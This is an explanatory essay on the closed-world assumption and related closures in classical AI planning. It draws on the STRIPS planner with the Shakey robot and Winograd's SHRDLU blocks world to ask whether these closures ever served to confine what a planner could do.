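# The closed-world assumption in AI planning as a boundary on what a planner considers

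## What it means to close a planner's world

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with planners, programs that work out a sequence of actions in advance. A planner starts from a description of the current state, the possible actions, and the goal. No such description is complete. Classical planners filled the gaps with the closed-world assumption, the rule that a positive statement counts as false unless it follows from the description.

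Researchers also use "closed world" more loosely, for related rules about objects, names, effects and actions. The differences matter when asking whether a closed world was ever meant to keep a planner within limits or only made its reasoning computationally feasible.

### A robot, two rooms and a box

Suppose a robot can drive between an office and a storeroom and can push a box. Four conditions matter: the robot is in the office, the robot is in the storeroom, the box is in the office, and the box is in the storeroom. Each is a fluent, a condition whose truth can change over time. A state is a full list of which fluents are true, and a goal is a condition that the final state must meet. Say the robot starts in the storeroom, the box starts in the office, and the goal is to have the box in the storeroom.

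An operator is the planner's description of when an action is possible and what it changes. The operator for pushing the box to the store requires that robot and box are both in the office. Its effects make "robot in the office" and "box in the office" false, and make the matching conditions for the store true. Another push operator covers the return journey, and two more cover driving without the box. With these four operators, the planner can search for a plan. In the starting state neither push is possible, because the robot and the box are in different rooms, so the only available move is to drive to the office. From there the robot can drive back, which gains nothing, or push the box to the store, which meets the goal and completes a two-step plan.

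In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, but immediately added that they would never describe one completely. Their formulas give some facts about a situation and leave the rest open. A planner's state leaves nothing open, so whoever writes its list of fluents decides what there is to reason about.

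### The frame problem

The same example raises a difficulty in ordinary logic that did not arise in the search. The statement that driving to the office puts the robot in the office does not entail that the box is still there when the robot arrives. A person would assume this by common sense, but it cannot be deduced from the statement, and without it there is no proof that the push is possible.

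McCarthy and Hayes ran into this while trying to prove that a person can talk to someone by looking up their number and dialling it. They had premises for everything that seemed to matter: the caller has a telephone and a directory, the directory lists the other person, and the other person is at home. The proof failed because these premises didn't imply that, after the caller looked up the number, the caller still had the telephone and the other person was still at home. They rewrote the premise about looking up numbers to say that both facts still held afterwards, and called the addition "quite ad hoc".

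Additions of this sort pile up. With $A$ actions and $F$ fluents there are $A \times F$ pairs, and for every pair in which the action leaves the fluent alone, a naive description needs a statement to that effect, a frame axiom. If each action changes $k$ fluents, the number of frame axioms is

$$A \times (F - k)$$

which is close to $A \times F$ whenever $k$ is small. McCarthy and Hayes gave the round figure, $mn$ conditions for $n$ actions and $m$ fluents.

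Adding four fluents to the two rooms (the door is open, the office light is on, the store light is on, the box is red) brings the total to 4 actions and 8 fluents. Each driving action changes two fluents and each pushing action changes four, so 20 of the 32 action-fluent pairs need a frame axiom. That is tolerable, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, acknowledged in his draft *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) that one can write the axioms out when there are only a few actions and properties. With 50 actions, 200 fluents and four changes per action, the total is 9,800 axioms, nearly all of them too obvious for anyone to bother stating.

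The frame problem is the problem of saying what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. Its name comes from a remedy McCarthy and Hayes sketched, in which a programmer attaches fluents to a "frame" and describes each action by the fluents it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged". They suggested this because the list of unchanged facts would be too long. McCarthy's draft *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980) calls it neither feasible nor plausible to suppose that every account of an event lists everything the event leaves unchanged. Logicians have since produced several workable solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* treats the technical problem as more or less solved.

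### Five closures

One way to close a planner's description of the world is to assume that an action changes only what its description says it changes. There are at least four other such assumptions. Planners often make them together, so it is easy to miss that any one can be false while the others hold.

In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Raymond Reiter (1981) argued that a database is a theory in first-order logic with three separate assumptions built in: domain closure, unique names and the closed-world assumption. He thought the last was by far the hardest to formalise. These assumptions concern what exists and what is true. Planning also requires specifying what the actions do and which actions there are.

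Strictly speaking, the closed-world assumption concerns facts. Suppose "the door is locked" is a fluent, the driving operators require it to be false, and nobody has checked the door. Because the fact is missing from the starting state, the planner treats the door as unlocked and returns a plan that will fail if the door is locked. The assumption can also make the planner wrongly report that a goal is out of reach. If the box is in the office but whoever wrote the starting state forgot to include its position, the planner treats the box as being in neither room and finds no operator that can bring it to the store.

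Planners adopted a form of the 1969 presumption about effects called the STRIPS assumption, after a 1971 planner. It holds that an action changes only what its description lists as added or deleted. In the two-room example, the assumption fails if the office lamp's cord runs under the box, because pushing the box pulls out the plug. The light goes off, but the planner's state still lists it as on, so any later step that needs a lit office relies on false information. The assumption suits actions with few effects, but some have many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives detonating a bomb as a counterexample in its discussion of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's doubts about whether most things stay the same.

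Domain closure is the assumption that the objects named in the model are all the objects there are. It is harmless here as long as the goal concerns only the one named box. But if the goal is "every box is in the store" and there is a second box behind the office door that is not in the model, the planner reports success with that box still in the office. *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization* (2018) uses the term "open domains" for problems in which the agent does not know the universe of objects, and describes planning in them as significantly more complex than when the universe is known.

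The unique name assumption can also cause errors, because it means that different names always refer to different objects. Suppose the same box appears as Box on a floor plan and as Parcel on a delivery note, and someone enters both names in the model. If the goal is to have Box in the store and Parcel in the office, the planner returns a plan, but no robot can achieve the goal because the box can't be in both places.

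A planner also treats the listed operators as the only actions available. If the door is locked, the planner finds no way through unless somebody wrote an operator for turning keys, even if a key hangs beside the door and the robot has an arm. The same assumption excludes other people's actions, such as a cleaner carrying the box away while the robot is driving. Similar assumptions are common outside planning. According to *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* (2022), almost all existing automated systems for physical reasoning rely on a complete specification of the initial state and of exogenous events or actions, meaning those that originate outside the system.

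Researchers can drop one closure and keep the rest. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, by Babaian and Schmolze, presents PSIPLAN, a representation for agents whose knowledge has gaps and whose set of objects is unknown or even infinite, but whose actions are deterministic. The 2018 work on open domains also leaves objects unknown but fixes the object types and their properties in advance. "Open-world planner" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies which closure the designers relaxed.

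### Unknown facts and cancelled conclusions

Under the open-world assumption, a fact that is neither stated nor derivable is unknown, not false. The University of Texas at Austin's course note *Closed World Assumption* describes this as the normal assumption for logic, but gives a case where closure is sensible. If a company's database contains no employee over 80, there probably is none. Imielinski (1999), reviewing an earlier Reiter paper under the same title, *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the two assumptions equally reasonable ways of interpreting a database. The open-world assumption requires more computation. When the box's position is unknown, a planner has to find a plan that works in either case or send the robot to look, and $u$ unknown fluents can leave as many as $2^u$ states in play. According to *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020), a survey of the logic of situations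 that descends from McCarthy's work, reasoning from an arbitrary set of first-order facts is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every question. Restricting the facts to the equivalent of a relational database makes the reasoning tractable but brings in a closed world, which the survey calls "not really desirable for robotics". Less drastic compromises exist, such as PSIPLAN, which updates its state in polynomial time without enumerating the possible worlds.

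The closed-world assumption also makes a planner's reasoning non-monotonic, which means that a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. In classical logic, which is monotonic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. But a planner whose description mentions no locked door concludes that the door is unlocked, and it must withdraw that conclusion if "the door is locked" is added. The stock example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) also uses, is Tweety, a bird presumed to fly until it turns out to be a penguin. McCarthy and Hayes had already seen the need for something like this. They listed seven ways for the telephone call to fail, among them a torn-out page and a blind caller, and noted that the list could always be extended. They tentatively proposed an operator "normally" that would support the conclusion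 unless the system contained a statement to the contrary, such as that the phone system was out of order. Later formalisms, including circumscription and default rules, made the idea more exact. These methods don't supply missing facts, so the conclusion about the door changes only when a person or a sensor reports that it is locked.

### Two senses of confinement

Confinement is a limit meant to keep a system within a scope. It may limit the plans that a planner can consider or the effects of the planner's actions, and limiting the plans need not limit the effects. No operator in the two-room model switches off a lamp, so the planner cannot construct a plan to darken the office. But when the robot pushes the box, the lamp's plug comes out and the office goes dark. Conversely, a locked door that is missing from the model limits what the robot can do without limiting the plans. The planner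 can return plans that pass through the door, but the robot cannot leave the store.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a household example similar to the lamp. A robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates its records of the cup and of the cupboard's contents. Under what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, it leaves its other records unchanged. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon moves too, but the robot doesn't update any record of it because its goal did not directly involve a spoon.

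Closing the list of actions comes closest to restricting behaviour. A robot that executes only listed operators will never turn the key, because it has no command for doing so. But the list restricts only the robot's commands, not their consequences, and only while the robot takes instructions from no other source.

The first place to look for whether a closure was intended as confinement is the reasons its builders gave. McCarthy and Hayes justified frames by the number of conditions a programmer would otherwise have to write. Earlier in the same paper, they considered producing intelligent programs by simulated natural selection and called it a dangerous procedure, because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand "might get out of control". They did not connect that danger to frames. This is decent evidence that they did not think of frames as a restraint, though they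 could easily have left out a motive that had no bearing on their technical point.

We can also test a limit by how it behaves when the model is wrong. This test is better in one respect than relying on designers' stated reasons, because it does not depend on what anybody chose to write down. A restraint on a machine's effects has to work even when the model is wrong, since model errors are a common reason for a machine to do something that its plan did not contain. The locked door meets this requirement because it stops the robot whether or not the model includes a lock. The STRIPS assumption does not meet it, because the light goes out exactly when the model omits the flex. Designers who trusted their model too much might still have intended such a closure as confinement, so their stated reasons also count.

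## STRIPS and the robot Shakey

The planner behind the STRIPS assumption was used with a real robot. From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, built and programmed a motorised cart about the size of a small refrigerator. It had a television camera, an optical range-finder, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. The camera shook so much when the cart moved that the team called the robot Shakey.

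The project set out to build an automaton that could function independently in realistic environments, according to the 1966 report reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984). The first environment was easier, and the team described it as "real, but contrived". The boxes were plain blocks and wedges painted red, grey or white, the floor had no markings the camera could detect, and the lighting left almost no shadows. By the time of the experiments reported in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), Shakey's environment had seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes about two feet high. Describing a typical state took about 160 axioms.

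### One push, step by step

STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, produced Shakey's plans. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, gave each operator a precondition, a delete list and an add list. The precondition is a formula that the planner must be able to prove in its current model. The delete list names sentences that might no longer be true after the action, and the add list names sentences that the action makes true. Their operator for pushing an object $k$ from place $m$ to place $n$ reads, in words:

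- Precondition: the robot is at $m$ and $k$ is at $m$.
- Delete list: the robot is at $m$; $k$ is at $m$.
- Add list: the robot is at $n$; $k$ is at $n$.

In their worked example the robot has to gather three boxes in one place. Box 1 is at b, Box 2 at c, Box 3 at d, and the robot starts at a. STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the initial model. The attempt fails, but the unfinished proof shows which sentences would complete it, one of them being that Box 2 is at b. STRIPS looks for an operator whose add list could supply that sentence and finds the push. The push requires the robot to be where Box 2 is, so this becomes a subgoal, and driving from a to c achieves it. The planner can then apply the push from c to b:

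| Sentence | Before the push | Effect of the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is at c | in the model | deleted | not in the model |
| Box 2 is at c | in the model | deleted | not in the model |
| Box 1 is at b | in the model | carried over | in the model |
| Box 3 is at d | in the model | carried over | in the model |
| The robot is at b | not in the model | added | in the model |
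| Box 2 is at b | not in the model | added | in the model |

If $M$ is the old model, $D$ the delete list and $A$ the add list, the new model is

$$M' = (M \setminus D) \cup A$$

Under the STRIPS assumption, Boxes 1 and 3 keep their positions because they appear in neither of the push operator's lists. Two more steps, driving to d and pushing Box 3 to b, complete the plan.

Cordell Green, also at SRI, had earlier written a planner that worked entirely inside a theorem prover. It needed frame axioms, such as the axiom that objects stay put when the robot drives. Fikes and Nilsson reported that Green's program had failed to solve this version of the three-box problem, though it had solved an easier two-step version.

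Fikes and Nilsson warned readers to distinguish an operator from its action routine, the program that moves the robot. Applying an operator changes only the model, which is a list of sentences.

### Missing effects and missing facts

The 1971 STRIPS program made a closed-world assumption about the effects of actions but did not treat every missing fact as false, although people often describe it as a closed-world planner. Its model could hold any collection of first-order formulas, and the program used a theorem prover to determine what followed from them. Shakey's model could include a formula that placed a box in one of two rooms without specifying which. According to Nilsson, the model also included a grid for each room that marked the unexplored parts of the floor, so that the route-finding program could class a path as blocked, clear or unknown.

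An example from Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note on the program, shows the difference. The goal is to have object B at k and object C anywhere except c, where it starts. Under the closed-world assumption, pushing C away would be enough, because the push deletes "C is at c". STRIPS needed a proof that C was not at c, so Nilsson and Fikes attached a general rule to every model:

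$$\forall u\,\forall x\,\forall y\;\big[AT(u,x) \land x \neq y \rightarrow \neg AT(u,y)\big]$$

Under the rule, an object in one place is not in a different place. In the solution, the robot pushes C to b. The prover then derives that C is not at c from the rule, the sentence "C is at b", and the fact that b and c are different places. Without the rule, deleting the sentence "C is at c" would have left it undecided whether C was at c.

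When STRIPS failed to prove a sentence, it searched for an operator that would add the sentence to the model; it did not treat the sentence as false. This matters little for positive conditions, since under either reading the planner won't push a box until the model places the robot beside it. With negative conditions, it can change the plan. In the earlier two-room example, a closed-world planner sends the robot through a door that nobody has checked, while the 1971 STRIPS program would first have had to prove that the door was unlocked.

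Later versions of STRIPS dropped most of the logic. Brachman and Levesque's course slides *KR & R* (2005) represent the initial model as a list of ground atoms, which are simple statements about named objects such as "Box 2 is at c", and the goal as a list of atoms. The University of Edinburgh's slides *State-Space Search and the STRIPS Planner* likewise describe a propositional form in which a state is a set of propositions and an action adds some and removes others. Such a state cannot express "Box 2 is in one room or the other", or a general rule from which a prover could derive a negative fact. To check negative conditions, a planner therefore has to count a missing atom as false.

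The planner gains speed because checking a condition becomes a lookup instead of a proof. Fikes and Nilsson timed the 1971 program on three tasks, and theorem proving took between 73 and 85 per cent of the total time. For turning on a light switch, it took 83 of 113 seconds. The appeal of the simpler form is easy to understand, although the timings alone don't show why later researchers adopted it.

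PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, made the closed-world reading standard. Drew McDermott and others designed it in 1998 so that different planners could compete on the same problems. In ordinary PDDL, a problem file declares the objects and lists the atoms that are true at the start. Every other atom about those objects counts as false, and the declared objects are assumed to be the only ones, which is called domain closure. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a formal proof about planning in PDDL, represents a state as a valuation, which makes every atom either true or false.

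### Why Fikes and Nilsson closed the effects

Nilsson and Fikes introduced and justified the STRIPS assumption in the same passage of their 1970 note. Operators leave most of a model unchanged, and proving this again after every step is tedious. By naming only the relations that an operator affects and assuming that the rest remain valid, they expected to "drastically decrease the search effort required". They also stored each model as two short lists of differences from the initial model, because copying hundreds of formulas at every step was not feasible.

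Fikes and Nilsson (1993) gave much the same account more than twenty years later in *STRIPS, a retrospective*. Green's work had drawn their attention to the frame problem. Default logic and circumscription did not exist yet, they wrote, "and we did not invent them". Frustrated and wanting a planner that worked, they used what they called "ad hoc" representations of actions and kept logic for the individual states. They considered the result arguably the main technical contribution of STRIPS, but also called its solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed".

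According to the retrospective, STRIPS also assumed that only one action could occur at a time, that nothing changed except through the planned actions, and that actions were effectively instantaneous. Fikes and Nilsson suggested that early researchers may have needed such severe assumptions to make any progress on planning.

None of these reasons has to do with keeping the robot within bounds. The retrospective agrees with the 1970 note, which the researchers wrote before the program was finished, so they probably didn't tidy up their motives afterwards. The stronger evidence is that they wanted to get past the limits of their own system. In 1971 Fikes and Nilsson argued that any list of operators is finite and that a planner should be able to solve problems just beyond it by chaining operators together. They warned against problems far beyond it only because the search would become too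 large. A year later the system could save a plan as a macro-operator and reuse it, which let STRIPS find an eleven-step plan for a problem it could not otherwise solve. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described single robots, single goals and static environments as "traditional constraints" that researchers could relax, which would be a strange way to describe safeguards.

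The operator list included actions that Shakey could not perform. To turn on the light switch, STRIPS planned for the robot to push a box under it and climb up, although Shakey could not climb boxes or work switches. The 1972 operators for opening and closing doors also had no working routines behind them. The list was probably not meant as a set of permitted actions, since a designer would have had little reason to permit impossible ones.

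Shakey's low-level motor control did include something closer to a restraint. According to Nilsson, the robot would not move while one of its touch sensors, the "cat-whiskers", was engaged, and it stopped whenever its push bar lost contact. Programs could override both reflexes, but otherwise the reflexes limited the robot's movements regardless of what the model contained, even when Shakey ran into a box that was missing from the model.

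### When the assumption is sound

For years nobody had stated exactly when it was safe to carry sentences over. Fikes and Nilsson credited the logician Vladimir Lifschitz with supplying a satisfactory account in *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987). Lifschitz compared an operator's description with the action it is supposed to describe. Write the description as $(P, D, A)$, for precondition, delete list and add list, and treat the action as a function from one state of the world to the next. The description is sound if the following hold in every state where $P$ is true:

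1. The action is possible.
2. Every sentence in $A$ is true afterwards.
3. Every atomic sentence that was true before, and is not in $D$, is still true afterwards.

He allowed compound sentences in the model only if they are true in every state, like the rule that an object is in one place at a time. If the initial model is true and all the descriptions are sound, then every model that the planner computes is also true. The proof shows that each step keeps the model true. Every sentence in the new model was either added by the operator or carried over by the planner. The second condition makes the added sentences true. The third condition covers the atomic sentences that were carried over, and the compound ones are true in every state. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* gives a computer-checked proof of a version of this theorem.

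The restriction on compound sentences is necessary. Suppose someone adds "Box 2 or Box 3 is at c" to the model in the three-box example. This is true before the push, because Box 2 is at c. After the push, Box 2 is at b and Box 3 is at d, so the sentence is false. But it is not on the delete list, so a planner that removes only the listed sentences will keep it.

An atomic sentence in the model can also become false. In Fikes and Nilsson's example, two boxes, B1 and B2, stand side by side. The planner derives "B1 is next to B2" from their positions and stores it in the model. The push operator deletes only positions, so this sentence remains after the robot pushes B1 across the room. If the goal is for the boxes to end up side by side, STRIPS can then prove that the goal has been met even though the boxes are apart.

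To repair this, Fikes and Nilsson chose a set of primitive predicates, such as those for position, and had each operator update only these. Every other sentence carried a record of the primitive sentences it depended on, and STRIPS used it only if they were all still in the model. The repair fails if somebody enters "B1 is next to B2" directly without recording what it depends on. Lifschitz had noticed this weakness by 1985. Adding a true sentence to a working STRIPS system can break it, because there may be no operator that deletes the sentence when it stops being true.

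Fikes and colleagues ran into another version of the problem when they generalised plans for reuse by replacing the names of specific boxes and places with variables. A plan might push one box to one place and a second box to another. If both box variables later stand for the same box, the second push should delete the result of the first. The generalised plan didn't delete it, so its final model had the same box in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues called this an "embarrassment" and fixed it by keeping the first result only if the two boxes were different.

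In Lifschitz's account, soundness depends on how well a description fits the world, so nobody can establish it from the operator's text alone. The same push operator from the two-room example is sound in most offices but unsound in the one where the lamp's cord runs under the box.

The STRIPS assumption and the closed-world assumption interact when an operator deletes too much. On this account, soundness requires everything in the model to be true but allows truths to be missing, so an unnecessary deletion is safe and only leaves the planner with less information. Nilsson and Fikes relied on this in 1970. Their rule deleted every clause that contained a listed atom, which would have included the sentence about Box 2 or Box 3, and they accepted that it would sometimes delete clauses unnecessarily. In PDDL, unnecessary deletions would introduce errors because a deleted atom counts as false,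 so anyone who writes operators for a closed-world planner has to get the deletions exactly right.

### Checking the plan against the rooms

When Shakey carried out its plans, the resulting state often differed from the one STRIPS had predicted. Fikes and Nilsson attributed the difference to the world model, the robot's effectors, or both. They pointed out that earlier work on problem solving had largely avoided this issue, because moves in chess and puzzles have the effects described. With a physical robot, the team needed a program to check after each step whether the rest of the plan still made sense. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described the first version of this program, PLANEX1.

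The monitor did not compare the whole predicted state with the actual one. An exact match is rare, and most differences have no bearing on the plan. Instead it computed a kernel for each step, the set of sentences that must be true at that point for the remaining steps to succeed. The computation runs backwards from the goal. For a plan with $n$ steps, the last kernel, $K_{n+1}$, contains the sentences used to prove the goal. Each earlier kernel is

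$$K_i = S_i \cup (K_{i+1} \setminus A_i)$$

where $S_i$ is the set of sentences used to prove the precondition of step $i$, and $A_i$ is what that step adds. The four-step plan for gathering the boxes has these kernels:

| Kernel | Sentences that must be true | What the robot does if they are |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Boxes 1, 2 and 3 are at b | stops, because it has reached the goal |
| 4 | The robot and Box 3 are at d; Boxes 1 and 2 are at b | pushes Box 3 to b |
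| 3 | The robot, Box 1 and Box 2 are at b; Box 3 is at d | drives to d |
| 2 | The robot and Box 2 are at c; Box 1 is at b; Box 3 is at d | pushes Box 2 to b |
| 1 | The robot is at a; Box 1 is at b; Box 2 is at c; Box 3 is at d | drives to c |

After every step, PLANEX1 looked for the highest-numbered kernel that it could prove and continued from there. If the first push fails and leaves the robot and Box 2 at c, kernel 2 is true and the robot pushes again. If somebody brings Box 3 to b while the robot is busy with Box 2, and the model includes the change, kernel 5 is true after the push and the robot stops early. If Box 1 has disappeared from b, no kernel is true and STRIPS has to plan again. It treats each kernel as a possible target, since one or two extra steps are often enough to get back to the old plan.

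Working backwards from the goal also let the monitor skip pointless steps, which STRIPS sometimes produced. Its plan for the light switch has the robot climb onto a box, climb off again and only then push the box to the switch. Fikes and colleagues noted that the monitor skips a pair of steps like this because they leave the situation unchanged.

Kernels overlap a good deal. "Box 1 is at b" is in all five kernels above, and testing it five times with a slow theorem prover would be wasteful. Fikes therefore arranged the sentences in a triangular table, which the team later called a triangle table. Each row holds the sentences one step needs, and a final row holds those the goal needs. Each column holds the sentences one step supplies, and an extra column on the left holds those from the initial model. Every kernel is a rectangle that includes the table's lower left corner. The monitor scans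 the table so that it tests no entry twice, and one failed entry rules out every kernel that contains it.

Fikes illustrated the monitor with a scenario in which the robot has to push boxes B1, B2 and B3 together, but its model contains three errors. The model places B1 away from B2 when the two are next to each other, omits box B5, and lists door D1 as open when it is closed. STRIPS makes a six-step plan that begins with driving to B1. On the way, the robot bumps into B5, backs off, takes a picture and adds the box to the model. It tries another route and finds nothing where B1 should be, so it takes another picture and corrects B1's position. PLANEX1 can now prove that B1 is next to B2 and skips the step of pushing them together. The robot drives to D1 and finds it closed. Since no kernel is true any longer, STRIPS makes a new plan that brings B3 through a third room.

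Fikes called this scenario "anticipated", so it shows what the designers expected, not how well the robot performed. They expected the robot's model to contain incorrect facts and to leave out some objects. STRIPS could not reason about B5 while planning, but the robot could add B5 to the model as soon as it touched it, so the set of objects was closed only until the robot bumped into a new one.

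The retrospective acknowledges that the monitor assumed sensor reports were correct and did not send the robot to look when it couldn't determine whether a sentence was true. The monitor also tested kernels against the model, so if a cleaner moved a box while Shakey was in another room, it could not detect the change until a sensor picked it up.

Kernels also leave out everything the plan does not need. If pushing Box 2 pulls out the plug of a lamp, no kernel in the three-box plan mentions the lamp. Even if the robot detected that the light had gone off and corrected its model, PLANEX1 would find the next kernel true and continue pushing boxes.

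## SHRDLU and the blocks world

Shakey's rooms were simple but physical, so a box could stand in one without appearing in the robot's model. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at about the same time, did not have this problem because its world existed only inside a computer. A user typed English sentences, and the program answered questions about toy blocks on a table and moved them on request. Winograd (1971) explained in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* that the researchers pretended to be talking to a simple robot with a hand and an eye. The robot was a drawing on a display screen, and SHRDLU was its name in the program's database.

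If a closed world ever works as a boundary, it should do so here, since one person decided what the world contained.

### A table with nothing hidden

The scene had a table, a box, the robot's hand, and several blocks and pyramids. Each object had a size, a shape, a colour and a position, given by three coordinates between 0 and 1200. Objects could not rotate. Winograd assumed that the robot's eye had already seen the whole scene, so the database was complete when a conversation began. The display program drew the scene from this database, so Winograd did not have to make his model match real rooms, as Shakey's team did.

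Late in the sample conversation, the user says that five blocks were to the left of the box at an earlier moment. The program replies "NO, ONLY FOUR OF THEM" and lists a red cube, two large green cubes and a large red block. SHRDLU recorded which objects moved, when and where to, so it could work out where everything had been at that moment. Its answer is right only if the database includes every block (domain closure), never gives one block two names (unique names), and has all the positions (the closed-world assumption). Winograd comments that the program checked the user's statement because it had complete information about basic properties such as location.

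Winograd did not treat every subject this way. Earlier in the conversation, the user says that he likes blocks that are not red but dislikes anything that supports a pyramid. SHRDLU accepts this because Winograd chose liking as a relation that the program would know about only from the user. When the user asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, the program answers "I DON'T KNOW" because the scene contains no example and it can't easily find out without examining the robot's own programs. The user then orders it to stack two pyramids, and it tries, fails and says that it can't.

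Winograd wrote the reasoning part of SHRDLU in PLANNER, Carl Hewitt's programming language. A goal in PLANNER failed if the database did not contain it and no rule could establish it. To check whether a cube supported every pyramid, the program searched for a pyramid that the cube did not support and answered yes if it found none. "Every" therefore meant "every one I know about". Winograd wrote that neither PLANNER nor the design of his language programs required this. He had done it "as a convenience" and intended to change it once the system could discuss universal statements. His account is direct evidence that he closed the world for convenience rather than to restrain the robot.

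### Planning with three commands

At the lowest level the robot could do only three things: move its hand, grasp an object and let go. Everything else was a sequence of these. Suppose the hand is holding block B2 and the user wants it to grasp B1, which has a pyramid on top. The program plans as follows:

1. It checks that B1 is the kind of object the hand can pick up.
2. It finds that the hand is full, so it looks for an empty space on the table, using the stored sizes and positions of all the objects, and plans to put B2 there.
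3. It finds the pyramid on B1 and plans to get rid of that too. This requires grasping the pyramid, so the program calls its grasping routine from within the same routine.
4. It plans to move the hand to the top centre of B1 and grasp it.

The hand stays still until the plan is complete. If B2's new position would block a later step, PLANNER goes back to that choice and tries another place. The routines also reject some impossible steps, such as moving a block into a space that another object occupies or releasing a block with nothing underneath it.

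SHRDLU relied on a version of the STRIPS assumption when it updated a block's position. After each move, other routines automatically updated what rested on what and which objects had clear tops. This avoided the kind of outdated statement about neighbouring boxes that had been a problem in STRIPS. SHRDLU also cleared an object before grasping it, so nothing on top could move with it unrecorded, like the spoon in the cup.

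The STRIPS assumption was safe in SHRDLU's blocks world because the robot's actions were the only events that could occur. The clock advanced only when something in the scene moved. Nobody else could remove a block between two steps of a plan, and no objects had hidden connections, such as a lamp cord running under a box.

### Why the MIT researchers kept the world small

Researchers at MIT called a domain like this a micro-world. Seymour Papert, who supervised Winograd's thesis, and Marvin Minsky had already given micro-worlds a section in their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970), written for the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. A year later, their *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971) described a micro-world as a "fairyland", so simplified that almost every statement about it would be false of the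 real world.

Minsky and Papert argued for such small domains mainly on the grounds that a young science should begin by understanding a few particular problems very thoroughly, because this brings out difficulties and phenomena that general speculation misses. They were also unhappy with automatic theorem provers, which did a presentable job on small, carefully prepared bodies of knowledge but ground to an "exponential stop" as researchers relaxed the restrictions. They preferred to look for better ways of organising particular kinds of knowledge rather than for faster or more general deduction. A small domain let them build a complete problem-solver and see how its parts worked together.

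They also thought that false models were useful for reasoning about real things. In their example, an engineer first treats a physical system as perfectly rigid and frictionless. The equations give infinite resistance to disturbance at a certain frequency, which is absurd, but the engineer recognises it as a sign that the real system has a resonance nearby. The engineer then switches to a model with damping and finds two finite resonances close together. The new model is probably very bad at distant frequencies, but this does little harm because the engineer knows it and uses the model only near the resonance.

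These are all arguments about research and understanding. The nearest thing to a safety concern is their remark that larger systems would have to use micro-worlds without being misled by the ways they depart from the truth, which treats the simplification as a source of error to be managed. Winograd's stated goals were similar. He wanted to build a practical system for understanding language and to better explain how language and intelligence work. He did mention "dangers" in letting a program accept new statements from a user, but he was worried that it would accumulate separate facts with no organisation.

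Minsky and Papert also intended to move beyond the boundary. They wanted several micro-worlds to learn how to "knit them together", and they hoped to use the simple solutions from each as plans for more sophisticated systems. They probably would not have wanted this if they had valued the boundary as a restraint.

### Does the closure confine the program?

SHRDLU's simulated world confined the program, even if nobody built it for that purpose. Every plan SHRDLU could make was a sequence of the three basic commands, and each command changed only the database and the picture on the screen, so no plan could move anything outside the simulation. The limit on plans and the limit on effects, which differed when the two-room robot pulled out a lamp's plug, were the same here. The limit held even if the program made mistakes, because a faulty update routine could spoil only the simulated scene.

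The argument has small exceptions, because SHRDLU used memory on a time-sharing computer and printed sentences that a person read, and its model of blocks and pyramids covered neither effect. The argument is sound for moving objects, though, and the remaining question is which part of the system confined the program.

If Winograd had kept the simulation but dropped the closed-world assumption, SHRDLU would have had to allow for blocks missing from its database. It would have answered "at least four" instead of "only four", and it would have had trouble deciding whether a space was empty. Its hand would still have been unable to touch anything outside the screen, because it was a drawing.

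Winograd noted that SHRDLU's three basic commands could in theory go directly to a physical robot. If the program controlled a mechanical arm instead of a drawing and kept the closed-world assumption, the arm could affect objects that the planner did not consider. For example, if somebody put a cup on the table without entering it in the database, the routine that looks for empty space would count the cup's position as free, and the arm might set a block down on the cup.

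So the simulation did the confining, and the reasoning rule did not. The closed-world assumption was reliable in SHRDLU for a related reason. Let $W$ be the set of atomic facts true in the world and $D$ the set that the program can derive from its database. The assumption gives no false negatives when

$$W \subseteq D$$

In the simulated world, the database $D$ determines where the blocks are, so it cannot omit any fact about their positions. On a physical table, the designer has to inspect the table to make $W \subseteq D$ true, and anyone can make it false again by putting down a cup. The rule is the same in both cases, but the designer has less control over the physical world.

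SHRDLU's simplified physics would also have caused errors on a real table. An object rested on whatever was directly below its centre of gravity, so it could have only one support. Winograd pointed out that a simple bridge does not count as supported under this definition, and that an actual robot would need a more general one. If a plank lay across two blocks, the program would have recorded both blocks as having clear tops.

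Even within the simulation, the closed-world assumption held only for things Winograd had made. The user was a real person with preferences that the database might lack. For a yes-or-no question about definite objects, SHRDLU's general procedure was to try to prove the statement and answer "no" if the proof failed, so a user who liked the table but had never said so would presumably get the wrong answer to "do I like the table?"

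### Joining micro-worlds together

Researchers still hoped to extend these worlds after SHRDLU's first version. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, Minsky and Papert (1973) planned more powerful problem-solving with SHRDLU, computer vision outside the blocks world, and a demonstration combining language, vision and action.

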